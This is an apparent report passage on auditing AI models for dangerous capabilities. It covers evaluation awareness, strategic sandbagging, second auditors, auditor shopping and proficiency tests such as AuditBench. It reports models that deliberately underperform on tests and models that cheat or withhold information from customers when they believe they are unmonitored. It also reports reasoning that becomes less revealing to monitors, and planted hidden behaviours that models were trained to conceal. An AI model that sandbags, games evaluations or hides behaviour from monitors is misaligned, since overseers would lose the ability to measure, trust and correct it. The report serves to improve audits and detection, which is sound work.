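The model may therefore have had no tendency to sandbag, or it may have recognised a trap and avoided it. Those samples do little to distinguish the two explanations.

The other 48% of the samples are more informative. Even if every wrong answer came from that group, GPT-5.5 would have scored about 99.2% on it, assuming each sample counted equally. Its performance was therefore nearly perfect whether or not it showed awareness of the test in writing. This favours the innocent explanation, unless the model often recognised the test without saying so.

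### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is becoming more visible in many leading models. In Apollo's tests of OpenAI models, moderate or stronger signs of it appeared in 11.7% of samples from an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex, 17.3% from an early GPT-5.4 and 22.1% from GPT-5.5. In a later set of tests at a high reasoning setting, the rate was 27.7% for GPT-5.5 and 41.1% for Astra, rising to 50.6% at Astra's maximum setting. Apollo had three days to test Astra and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

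Models from companies other than OpenAI also show evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* says Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate Apollo had observed up to May 2026. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from a behavioural audit.

A fall in these rates would not necessarily be good news. Apollo said of GPT-5.6 Sol, in a statement quoted by Forkast, that a lower rate could mean the model was less aware of the test or that evaluators could see less of its awareness. The rates can also be misleadingly high, because a model may suspect a test when there isn't one. Awareness appeared in 0.76% of the original transcripts from real coding work at OpenAI. When OpenAI had Astra continue copies of that work in a simulation, the rate was 9.6%, so even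 close imitations of real tasks seem to raise suspicion.

More realistic tests should help, but they may become harder to make. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that larger models rely less on a test's format and more on its context to recognize that they are being tested. An auditor can easily replace multiple-choice questions with ordinary requests, but disguising the context of a dangerous-capability test is much harder because the test has to ask for something dangerous.

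Recognising a test does not by itself lower a model's score, as GPT-5.5's results show. The model might try harder instead. For an audit to miss a capability because of strategic sandbagging, the model must also have some reason to fail, act on it consistently, and avoid detection.

### How likely strategic sandbagging is in current models

Several findings suggest that models rarely hide capabilities from auditors. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, behaved well only when they thought someone was watching. None did so reliably. The models either declined to misbehave out of honesty or misbehaved while acknowledging that they were in a test. Apollo Research found low rates of sandbagging in GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 did not sandbag on the tests designed to encourage it. Ordinary training also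 pushes models towards high scores, so a model would need a stronger reason to seek a low one.

According to Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, GPT-5 sandbagged strategically, to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Apollo noted that the goals in the model's instructions strongly affected its deceptive behaviour, so this may be weak evidence of how it would act without them. In September 2025, Apollo also found evidence of sandbagging, along with strong evaluation awareness, in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

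Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was sandbagging on safety-related tasks it disliked. This is one researcher's suspicion, not a measurement. But OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning could become less revealing without any instruction to hide it. In one test, OpenAI told the model to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught every successful attack when the prompt did not mention monitoring, but far fewer when it did.

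Apollo's research from July 2026 found that the reinforcement learning used in production makes models more inclined to seek reward, which may mean doing whatever they believe the grader wants. This should produce high scores in most capability tests. But if a model inferred that its developer would prefer a low score on a biological weapons test, the same tendency could lower its score, even without a hostile goal.

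Strategic sandbagging is probably uncommon when current models take ordinary dangerous-capability tests. The evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes mainly from tests that the models could often recognise. If an auditor has good reason to put the chance of sandbagging at 5%, a well-designed audit can still produce a strong negative result. In the hypothetical network audit, the auditor assumed a 90% chance that no refusal, broken task or deliberate underperformance went unnoticed. If Astra's results led the auditor to lower that figure to 70%, the audit's sensitivity would fall from 63% to 49%.

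### What evidence would settle it

Developers and auditors could use training on correct demonstrations to look for sandbagging in current models. They would train a model on a few examples each of a dangerous task and an equally difficult harmless one, then compare the gains. If scores consistently rose much more on the dangerous tasks, across several models and subjects, that would suggest the models had been holding back. Similar gains would make selective sandbagging less likely, although a model that sandbagged on everything could still go undetected. The tasks also need to be well matched, because models may have seen less material on dangerous subjects in training and so have more left to learn.

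Haroen and colleagues offer a different test, which changes whether a model believes it is being watched. They instructed two open models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.1, to pursue a hidden goal only when they were confident that nobody was monitoring them. Telling the models that monitoring was off often failed to convince them, because they suspected a trap. The researchers then trained the models on fictional documents that made the claim more believable.

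In one experiment, Kimi played a sales assistant with a reason to hide its company's bad practices from a customer. When told that monitoring was off, it withheld the information in 11% of runs before the training and 90% afterwards. In a coding test, DeepSeek's cheating rate under the same condition rose from 16% to 58%, but it did not cheat in any of its 100 monitored attempts, before or after the training. A third model, which already tended to seek reward and was not told to hide a goal, also became more sensitive to monitoring.

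An auditor could apply this method to a capability claim by teaching the model that a certain notice means nobody is testing it, then checking whether it does better on dangerous tasks when the notice appears. An improvement would be good evidence of sandbagging. No improvement would be weaker evidence against it, since the model might still not believe the notice, and Haroen and colleagues say that a null result does not rule out a hidden tendency. The training also often damaged the models' reasoning until the researchers added a step to limit the harm. In a capability test, such damage could lower scores and hide an improvement.

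The European Union's code of practice already requires elicitation that minimises the risk of sandbagging, and safety margins that allow for the limits of the assessment (Apollo Research, 2026). Evaluators could base these margins on evidence by comparing test results with what users achieve after release. Auditors would have to take concealment much more seriously if users with similar tools and budgets regularly got a model to complete tasks it had failed in an audit. They could justify a low estimate of s if such cases were rare over several generations of models.

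## Split samples and second opinions

A second auditor with different tasks and a different harness may find a capability that the first one missed. But a model that sandbags in one audit will probably sandbag in the next, and two auditors who use the same poor harness will both record low scores. A second opinion is therefore less valuable the more often the two auditors miss the same things.

### How other fields split a sample

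Drug testers and weapons inspectors have detailed rules for second tests. The Department of Transportation's rule for US workplace testing, DOT (2000), requires a collector to pour at least 30 mL of urine into one bottle and at least 15 mL into another, then seal both in front of the employee. A laboratory tests the larger portion and may not open the other. An employee who tests positive has 72 hours to ask for the unopened bottle to be tested at another certified laboratory. If that laboratory also finds the drug, the positive result is final. If it doesn't, officials must cancel the test and notify the regulator.

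Sport works in a similar way. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA)'s *2027 International Standard for Laboratories* (2026) requires at least two independent reviews of all initial test data, including data that point to a negative. A positive gets much more scrutiny. Two certifying scientists must review it, and the laboratory may ask outside experts for a second opinion before reporting it. The athlete can then ask for a test of a sealed "B" sample and watch the laboratory open it. WADA normally has the same laboratory do both tests. If the B test is negative, the overall result is negative, and the laboratory must investigate why the two tests differed.

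Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected country may keep part of every sample. If inspectors send samples away for analysis, at least two laboratories must examine them. *Sampling and Analysis*, a fact sheet from the OPCW, which carries out the inspections, describes dividing a sample into eight portions: one for the inspected country, two for tests on site and five in reserve for laboratories elsewhere. This rule doesn't depend on a positive result, so it is closer to what an AI audit needs.

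The drug-testing rules mainly protect the accused. A laboratory that tests the second bottle only after a positive result can overturn that result, but it can't correct a false negative. The rule makes sense if the tests rarely miss anything. If each laboratory detects a drug 99% of the time, requiring both to find it still catches 98% of users. A capability audit may miss far more than that, and a miss may do much more harm than a false alarm, so copying the drug-testing rule would protect the developer when the audit should protect the public.

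Sport deals with false negatives in other ways. If a measurement is above a threshold but within the margin of error, WADA has the laboratory report a negative and recommend that officials consider targeting the athlete for further tests. Anti-doping bodies can also store negative samples and re-analyse them later with better methods. The International Testing Agency (2022) completed such a programme for the London 2012 Olympics. It covered 2,727 samples and led to sanctions for 73 violations and the withdrawal of 31 medals. A new test for long-lasting traces of steroids revealed most of the violations.

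The programme selected samples by risk, so its results don't show how often the original tests missed doping in general. They do show the limits of a second opinion, since a different laboratory using 2012 methods would probably have missed most of the same cases. Developers could allow similar re-analysis by storing the exact checkpoint that an auditor passed. The anti-doping code allows ten years for re-analysis, but a year or two might be enough in AI, where methods improve much faster.

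### What to split in an AI audit

Testing uses up a urine sample but not a model, so a developer can give any number of auditors access to the same checkpoint. Secret test tasks are scarcer, because a developer that has seen them can prepare a model for them. It therefore makes more sense to split the tasks, the auditors or the scoring than to split the model.

An auditor can split the tasks, showing some to the developer and hiding the rest. The developer's staff may notice a broken task or a missing tool in the shared part, and comparing results on the two parts provides a check on the developer. In the hypothetical network audit, the auditor could randomly divide 24 of its 25 practice networks into 12 shared and 12 hidden. If the model completed the attack on six hidden networks and no shared ones, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a random split would put all six successes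 in the hidden half only 0.7% of the time. The developer might have trained the model to fail on the shared networks.

The hidden successes would already have shown the capability, but the gap would also be a reason to distrust the developer's negative results. The check needs many tasks and a model that succeeds fairly often. With three successes instead of six, the same pattern would appear by chance 11% of the time.

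Two auditors can also work separately on the same checkpoint, with no contact until both have submitted their conclusions. The developer has to freeze the checkpoint, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the auditors disagree or the model has changed. Even then, chance could make their scores differ. When the UK institute tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, one completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and the other in six. If a single checkpoint succeeded 45% of the time, two auditors making ten attempts each would see a gap at least that large in about a quarter of cases. They should therefore compare the range of success rates consistent with each score, as well as the scores themselves.

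The second auditor can repeat the first one's tests or design its own. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an exact repeat may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, from the prompts to the scoring rules, and assessors often have difficulty getting these. Small changes in wording, or in a setting that controls how random the model's answers are, can alter the results.

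The cheapest option is to have someone else score the same transcripts without seeing the original scores. This could catch a success the scoring software missed, a refusal counted as a failure, or a cheating attempt the auditor misclassified. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating, so two scorers could easily reach very different conclusions from the same runs.

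A second scorer can't make up for a poor harness or unsuitable tasks, because those affect the runs before anyone scores them. The network audit had a 10% chance of an unnoticed refusal, broken task or deliberate underperformance. If a second scorer halved that chance, the audit's sensitivity would rise only from 63% to about 66%.

### Whether one finding is enough

With two auditors, someone has to decide what counts as a positive result. If each auditor detects a dangerous capability 60% of the time and their errors are independent, both will miss it in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of dangerous models, so at least one will find it in 84%. False alarms also increase. If each auditor wrongly reports a capability in 5% of safe models, at least one will do so in 1 − 0.95², or about 10%.

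If a positive result requires both auditors to find the capability, false alarms almost disappear, but sensitivity falls from 60% with one auditor to 36% (0.6 × 0.6). The table shows what each rule means for a reader who starts with a 20% probability that the model is over the threshold.

| Rule | Sensitivity | False positives | Probability of being over the threshold after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
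| One auditor | 60% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Either finding counts, independent mistakes | 84% | 10% | 4.2% |
| Either finding counts, misses correlated at 0.5 | 72% | 10% | 7.2% |
| Both must find it, independent mistakes | 36% | 0.25% | 14% |

If 200 of 1,000 models were dangerous, one auditor would catch 120 of them and wrongly flag 40 of the safe ones. Two independent auditors, under a rule that either finding counts, would catch 168 and wrongly flag 78. The second auditor therefore catches 48 more dangerous models but adds 38 false alarms, which is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model is much worse than delaying a safe one. If the auditors' misses are correlated at 0.5, the second auditor catches only 24 more dangerous models and still adds 38 false alarms, which is still worthwhile if the harm is severe enough.

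Requiring both auditors to find the capability also discards information, because a disagreement between them is itself evidence of danger. Exactly one of two independent auditors will report the capability in 48% of dangerous models and only 9.5% of safe ones. A disagreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 5 and raises a 20% probability of danger to 56%, or to 39% if the auditors' misses are correlated at 0.5. Auditors who report that they "did not agree that the model was dangerous" could have found fairly strong evidence that it was.

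### When both auditors miss the same thing

If each auditor misses a capability with probability m, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the probability that both miss it is m² + ρm(1 − m). With m at 0.4 and ρ at 0.5, this is 0.16 + 0.12, or 28%, so the pair's sensitivity is 72%. The second auditor then finds only 30% of the capabilities that the first one missed, instead of the 60% it would find if their misses were uncorrelated. If ρ is 1, it finds none of them.

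Chemical-weapons inspectors face a similar problem. The OPCW identifies chemicals by comparing measurements with a database of more than 5,000 compounds, and acknowledges that a chemical made at an inspected site may be missing from it. Two laboratories that relied on the database alone would both miss such a chemical, however careful they were.

In an AI audit, the likely causes of failure shared by both auditors are easier to list than to measure. The network audit's 63% sensitivity depends on four conditions, each with a 90% chance of being met, and on having enough runs. The next table shows what a second, similar auditor would add if a failure of some conditions always affected both auditors and everything else varied independently. A finding by either auditor counts.

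| Conditions that the auditors share | Sensitivity with two auditors | Upper limit with any number of auditors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 100% |
| Whether the checkpoint has the model's full abilities | 82% | 90% |
| That, and whether refusals, broken tasks or sandbagging go unnoticed | 77% | 81% |
| Those, and whether the harness and budget are adequate | 72% | 73% |
| All four, including whether the tasks suit the model | 66% | 66% |

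The second auditor is very useful in the top rows but almost useless in the bottom one. Both auditors need the same checkpoint for their results to be comparable, so they share the risk that the developer supplied a weakened one. Checking the developer's records would address that risk better than adding a third auditor. The two auditors can still use different tasks and harnesses, and at least one should build its own harness, even if the developer's looks better.

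A less skilled second auditor can sometimes add more than a more skilled one. If the first auditor has a sensitivity of 60%, a second with a sensitivity of only 40% raises their combined sensitivity to 76%, provided its misses are independent of the first one's. A second auditor with a sensitivity of 60% raises it to only 72% if its misses correlate with the first one's at 0.5. A different background and method may therefore matter more than reputation in a second auditor.

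Two auditors can also give a rough estimate of how much both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose two auditors examine many models and each finds 30 dangerous capabilities, 18 of which both found. Auditor A found 18 of B's 30, which suggests that A finds about 60% of what is there. If A's 30 are 60% of the total, the total is about 50. Together the auditors found 42, so both missed about eight.

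This method needs no models with known answers, but it depends heavily on the auditors' misses being independent. If their misses were correlated at 0.5, both auditors would find about 24 of the 50 capabilities. The same calculation would then put each auditor's sensitivity at 80% and the number of capabilities missed by both at only one or two, when it was actually 14. High agreement between similar auditors can therefore make them look better than they are. The calculation also assumes that every finding is genuine.

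### Auditor shopping

A second opinion can make matters worse if the developer decides which opinions to publish. If a developer hires three independent auditors, each with a sensitivity of 80%, and publishes only a favourable report, a dangerous model will be left without one only if all three auditors find the capability. The probability of that is 0.8³, or 51%. In effect, the developer has secretly adopted the rule that a capability counts as detected only if every auditor finds it. With five auditors, the effective sensitivity falls to 33%.

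The published report may be honest and competent, but it would read the same if its author had been the only auditor. A reader who started with a 20% probability of danger and assumed a 5% false-positive rate would lower that probability to 5% on seeing the report. A reader who accounted for the two unseen audits would lower it only to 11%. If the developer had published all three reports and all were negative, the probability would be about 0.2%.

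When auditors tend to make the same mistakes, shopping among them does less damage, just as a second opinion does less good. If all three auditors always reached the same conclusion, hiring all of them would give the developer no better chance of a favourable report than hiring one. Shopping works best when auditors differ a lot, as they do in a young field. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside evaluators' methods vary in quality and that developers need to select them carefully. Being free to select also lets a developer choose an auditor whose tests are easy to pass, and then there is no unfavourable report to suppress.

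Other fields restrict who may choose the laboratory. *Article 6* of New Zealand's anti-doping rules gives the Sport Integrity Commission the exclusive right to choose it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Director-General of the inspecting organisation picks the laboratories from an approved list, so the inspected country has no say. In workplace testing, however, DOT lets the parties choose the second laboratory. That is less risky than it would be in AI, because both laboratories need the same certification and officials tell the regulator when the second laboratory fails to confirm a positive result.

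A public register of AI audits would be a modest start. Before testing begins, the auditor and developer would record the claim, the checkpoint and the expected completion date. The register would later show whether the auditor had reported, so readers could see, for example, that three audits took place and only one report appeared. A register would not stop a developer from choosing a weak auditor. An independent body could prevent that by assigning auditors from an approved list, but someone would first have to determine which auditors belong on it.

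### Second opinions in current AI audits

Several outsiders often examine the same model, but each may examine a different claim. OpenAI's four embedded evaluators, for example, have four different subjects. This division covers more risks with the few evaluators available, but if one evaluator misses something in its subject, none of the others is looking for it.

In a September 2026 open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations ask every leading AI company to admit several evaluation organisations. They also ask companies to allow and encourage evaluators to publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees. They oppose any payment that depends on the findings and want funding arrangements that protect evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions. These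 conditions would make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable evaluator. Readers could also use published disagreements as evidence, instead of seeing only a compromise.

The letter calls for evaluators "across a range of priority risk areas", so a company could meet this condition with one evaluator per area. Neither the letter nor the Frontier Model Forum's report includes a rule for dividing test material between auditors or for resolving disagreements. Some of the signatories work for organisations that would get more work if companies adopted the letter's proposals, though they signed in a personal capacity.

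The European Union's code of practice asks developers to have independent outsiders evaluate a model, with two exceptions. The first applies when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, an earlier one that has already been assessed, and the second when the developer has searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable, since there are only a few dozen evaluators in the world, but it means a model may not get even one outside opinion.

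Known disagreements between companies and outsiders suggest that a second opinion can reveal problems the company missed. METR's better score with an older Claude model exposed a weakness in Anthropic's elicitation, and outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety argument found a gap in its threat model. Repeating the companies' own tests would probably not have revealed either problem.

Disagreements between auditors are often hard to interpret. The Frontier Model Forum points out that, without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently, which makes their results difficult to compare. If one auditor reports a 20% success rate and another reports none, the difference could come from the tasks, the harness, the budget or the scoring.

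National AI institutes could separate these causes in joint tests. Two institutes would each bring a set of tasks and a harness, and run both task sets in both harnesses on one frozen checkpoint. If the scores changed with the harness but not with the tasks, elicitation would be the likely cause. The institutes could also use the results to measure how often they miss the same tasks, a first step towards estimating ρ. Success rates on ordinary tasks would not directly give the correlation for dangerous ones, but they would support a better estimate than guessing.

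Finding a problem also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluation reports and classified 179 of them as indicating a significant risk. For 154 of these 179 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of a wider group of 211 adverse findings, and only one case led to binding action.

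Companies may have fixed some of these problems without disclosing it, so the true rate of inaction is probably lower than 86%. Still, a second auditor improves safety only if a finding changes what the developer does. A second-opinion rule therefore has to specify both who does the second audit and the consequences of a finding.

### How to resolve a disagreement

A majority vote is a poor way to break a tie between auditors here because it adds little sensitivity. If three independent auditors each have a sensitivity of 60% and two must find the capability, the group's sensitivity is 65%. The two extra audits add only five percentage points, although they also reduce the false positive rate from 5% to 0.7%.

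A success is stronger evidence than a failure, but a vote counts them equally. An auditor who reports that a model completed an attack can hand over the transcript for others to check, while an auditor who saw only failures has nothing comparable to show. A third party should therefore check the disputed finding instead of repeating the whole search. Similarly, DOT tells the second laboratory to look only for the drug already found, at any concentration. If that laboratory can't confirm the drug, it may send the specimen to another laboratory to try again.

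An AI version could work as follows:

1. Both auditors submit their conclusions to a neutral body before either sees the other's.
2. If only one reports the capability, it gives the other its transcripts, harness and settings, and the other tries to reproduce the result on the same checkpoint.
3. If they still disagree, the neutral body appoints a third auditor, who decides only whether the success was genuine and whether it meets the agreed definition of the capability.
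4. Until that decision, the developer applies the safeguards for a model over the threshold.
5. The final report includes each auditor's original conclusion, even if the auditor later changes its mind.

Checking a finding is easier than searching for one, so the third auditor could be more reliable than the other two. If we assume that it confirms 95% of genuine findings and rejects 80% of false ones, two independent auditors with 60% sensitivity each would have a combined sensitivity of about 80% after its check, and false positives would fall from 10% to 2%. The hardest disputes may be about definitions, though. The auditors may agree on what a model did but not on whether a hint in the prompt counts as human help. Settling the definition before the test would prevent many such disputes.

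The third auditor should not reject a finding just because a few attempts fail to reproduce it. A model that completes an attack in 5% of attempts has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row. The original transcript may be enough to establish the capability if it shows a complete attack with no cheating. Failed attempts to reproduce the attack would then be evidence about how often the model succeeds, not whether it can.

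### What second opinions cost

Checking negatives takes many more audits than checking positives, because most models get a negative result. In the example of 1,000 models and one auditor with 60% sensitivity, 160 models get a positive result and 840 get a negative one. A rule like the one in drug testing, which rechecks only positives, would require at most 160 second audits, while a rule designed to catch missed capabilities would require 840.

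Computing is often the smaller part of the bill, since a second auditor could repeat a set of short cyber tasks for a few thousand dollars. Longer attacks cost more, and studies with people cost far more. After a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices, it would usually make sense to have a second team re-analyse the data before paying for another trial. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few people combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a dangerous subject. Two teams can work at the same time, so a second audit need not double the delay to a release, but it takes experts away from evaluating other models.

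This makes it reasonable to limit second opinions. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a targeted check of the developer's work may be enough for a model far from a threshold, while models near or above one may also need independent methods. A full second audit would then be automatic if the first result was close to the threshold, if scores were still rising at the end of the budget, or if a false negative could have the most severe consequences.

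Some of the remaining negatives also need second audits, because a model that appears far below a threshold may have fooled the first auditor or been tested with a poor harness. A neutral body could choose a tenth of them at random after the first audit, so that neither the auditor nor the developer knew in advance which results would be checked again. If 600 of the 840 negatives were not close to a threshold, this would add 60 audits. Each dangerous model among the 600 would have only a one-in-ten chance of a second audit, so the main benefit would be an estimate of how many such models the first auditors were missing.

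## How an auditor shows that it is competent

Having a second auditor recheck a random tenth of negative results would expose some of the first auditor's misses, but only afterwards, and only if the second auditor was good enough to find them. Someone who has to decide now whether to rely on a negative result needs a reason to think that the first auditor would have found the capability if the model had it.

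An auditor can show that it is competent with credentials and written procedures, a record of past audits, or measured results from a test on models whose abilities the organiser knows but the auditor doesn't. Credentials and procedures are evidence that the auditor works carefully, and a good record is evidence that it has found real problems before. Only measured results give an estimate of how often the auditor misses an ability that a model has.

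### How testing laboratories do it

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, covers staff, equipment, impartiality, record-keeping and the handling of samples. An accreditation body sends assessors to check whether a laboratory meets the standard. The accreditation lists the tests that the laboratory is competent to do, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water may not be accredited to measure pesticides.

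The standard also requires evidence of performance. A laboratory that develops its own method has to validate it, which can include measuring its detection limit. It must also compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can, usually by taking a proficiency test, which assesses the laboratory's own performance.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 17043, sets rules for the organisers of proficiency tests. An organiser prepares samples with known contents, checks that every laboratory receives effectively the same material, and makes sure the samples will not degrade before the laboratories analyse them. It keeps the answers secret until all the results are in and guards against laboratories sharing results with each other.

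The OPCW relies on proficiency tests to choose its chemical-weapons laboratories, which must also be accredited. In each test, a laboratory has 15 days to analyse a set of samples and report what they contain. To stay on the OPCW's list, it needs at least two A grades and a B in its three most recent tests. Missing a chemical lowers its grade, and it fails the test if it reports one that isn't there.

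The World Anti-Doping Agency tests its laboratories with some samples that they know are tests and others disguised as ordinary athletes' samples. Staff may take more care than usual when they know they are being tested, so the disguised samples are a better guide to routine work.

Much of this could apply to AI audits. An accreditation could cover cyberattacks and exclude biology, and an organiser could keep its test cases secret and change them every year. The scoring would need to change, though, because chemical-weapons and anti-doping laboratories face especially severe penalties for false positives, and a capability audit should penalise missed capabilities at least as heavily.

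Test samples are harder to make for AI audits than for chemistry. A chemist can add a measured amount of a substance to a bottle of water, but nobody can yet make a model whose skill at designing weapons is exactly at a threshold.

AI auditing mostly lacks the procedural layer as well. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) cites surveys that found auditors had no shared standards or tools. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of how AI components work together in larger systems. Fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification, and most of the audits had no independent outside auditor. The low percentage partly reflects how new the research is, since about two-thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals. Aerospace auditors, by comparison, must complete training in a named quality standard.

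### What a track record can show

Past findings are the best evidence of competence that most AI auditors can currently offer. METR, for example, has caught models cheating and exposed a weakness in how Anthropic elicited Claude's abilities. Such findings show that an auditor can catch some problems, but not what share it catches, because nobody has a list of the ones it missed.

An auditor's spotless record can be very weak evidence of competence. Suppose one in 20 of the models an auditor examines is over the threshold. An auditor that passed every model without looking would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of making no mistakes in ten audits. Even if it passed a dangerous model, its record would suffer only if somebody later discovered the error. A record also goes out of date quickly as models change.

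### Finding planted behaviours

The closest thing AI has to a proficiency test uses planted models, which researchers have given a known hidden property. For a game that Anthropic ran in 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. The objective was to do whatever the model believed the scoring system used in training would reward, even when users would not want it. The researchers then trained the model to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective.

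*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model.

This is encouraging about well-equipped auditors, but four results are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model. The game included no model without a hidden problem, so it could not measure how often auditors report a problem that isn't there.

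AuditBench, built by Sheshadri and colleagues, is much larger. It has 56 models, all made from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it and by training on fictional documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one stronger than the other. There is one model for each combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment method.

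The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if another AI model judged any of the ten guesses correct. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Runs that found the behaviour |
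|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many fragments of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many openings that the model's answers must begin with | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
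| Changes to the model's internal signals intended to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper mattered because the agent used the techniques poorly by itself. It never tried text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Some tools made the agent worse by distracting it. With Petri's transcripts, it questioned the model about a third as often, and it found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs instead of 60. But when the model was one that deferred to mistaken users, Petri raised the agent's successes from 17 runs to 41, so different tools found different behaviours.

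The agent could also miss the answer even when a tool revealed the right clue. In one model that cheated on programming tests, an analysis of the model's internal signals pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An auditor can therefore have excellent access and good tools and still miss what they reveal, so a list of its equipment is poor evidence of its competence.

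Detection depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool found about 85% of behaviours planted with documents but about 31% of those planted with demonstrations. The hardest group was the models trained on demonstrations and then given the stronger concealment training. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

If an auditor had qualified only on the models trained with documents, a reader might assume 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A negative result would then lower the reader's estimated probability of danger from 20% to about 4%. If real cases resembled the models trained with demonstrations, the correct estimate would be about 16%.

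### Why a planted behaviour is a different target

AuditBench tests whether an auditor can find a tendency, whereas a dangerous-capability audit looks for an ability. The capability audit is easier in one respect, because the auditor knows from the developer's claim what to look for and doesn't have to guess which of many possible behaviours a model is hiding.

Detecting a dangerous capability is harder in another respect than detecting the behaviours planted in AuditBench models. Many of those behaviours appear as soon as the auditor raises the right subject, but a model that can complete a 32-step network attack will not do so until someone gives it the right tools and a large enough budget. An auditor could therefore do very well on AuditBench with a harness that would not reveal that ability at all.

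Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that planting a behaviour through narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal signals, so their models may be easier to audit than one whose behaviour developed more diffusely. A capability from general training may leave no such distinctive trace. On the other hand, their agent was a small model with little tuning, and they expect that more work would improve its results. The AuditBench scores could therefore be too high or too low as a guide to real capability audits.

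A proficiency test for capability auditors would need models with known abilities. Test designers can get such models in several ways, each of which tests for a different kind of mistake.

| Source of the known capability | Mistake it would expose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train a capable model to hide an ability unless it receives a password | Failing to notice sandbagging | A trained lock may be easier or harder to remove than real sandbagging |
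| Disguise a model whose ability others have already brought out with great effort | Using a weak harness or a small budget | Auditors may recognise the model |
| Train a model in a difficult but harmless skill | Choosing unsuitable tasks or scoring them badly | The training may leave traces |

The disguised model is probably the most useful of these because its ability is natural. An organiser could give auditors Claude Mythos Preview without naming it and claim that it can't complete attacks like the UK institute's 32-step one. An auditor that used 10 million tokens per attempt would probably endorse this, but the organiser would know from the institute's results that the claim was false.

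### How large a qualifying test must be

An auditor with true sensitivity s has probability sⁿ of correctly reporting the capability in all n test models that have it. To show a sensitivity of at least 90% with 95% confidence, the test must include enough models that an auditor with exactly 90% sensitivity would report the capability in all of them less than 5% of the time. That auditor would do so 5.2% of the time with 28 models and 4.7% of the time with 29, so an auditor has to be right on all 29. This is the rule of three again, with missed cases in place of successful attacks.

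A test that allows one miss has to be longer. An auditor with a 90% detection rate has a 4.8% probability of catching at least 45 of 46 (0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵), so a score of 45 of 46 also meets the standard.

| Required result | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 90% | If it is 95% | If it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 of 29 | 4.7% | 23% | 75% |
| 45 of 46 | 4.8% | 32% | 92% |
| 59 of 61 | 4.9% | 41% | 98% |

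Even a good auditor, with a sensitivity of 95%, would fail the shortest test more than three times in four. Allowing retakes would help that auditor, but it would also help weaker ones pass. An auditor with a sensitivity of exactly 90% would have a 21% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, instead of the intended 5%.

An auditor has to catch 59 of 59 models to show a sensitivity of at least 95%, but only 14 of 14 to show at least 80%, and six of six to show at least 60%.

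These figures assume that the test models are independent. If the organiser makes them in groups of about four, using the same method within each group, an auditor that catches one will probably catch the rest of that group. With a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the design effect is 1.9, so 29 models provide about as much evidence as 15 independent ones. Catching all 29 would then show only that the auditor's sensitivity is at least about 82%. AuditBench's results suggest that a real test should vary how the models are made at least as much as it varies the subject.

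The result also applies only to models about as capable as those in the test. If every test model is far over the threshold, a perfect score is weak evidence that the auditor would catch one just above it. The organiser should include some models near the threshold and publish the results for each capability level.

### Benign decoys

An auditor that reported a capability in every model would score 29 of 29 if every model had it. The organiser therefore has to mix in models that lack the capability, without telling the auditor how many. AuditBench has no such models, and its agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. False positives do occur in practice, as in the sandbagging game, where the auditing team at first accused all three benign models.

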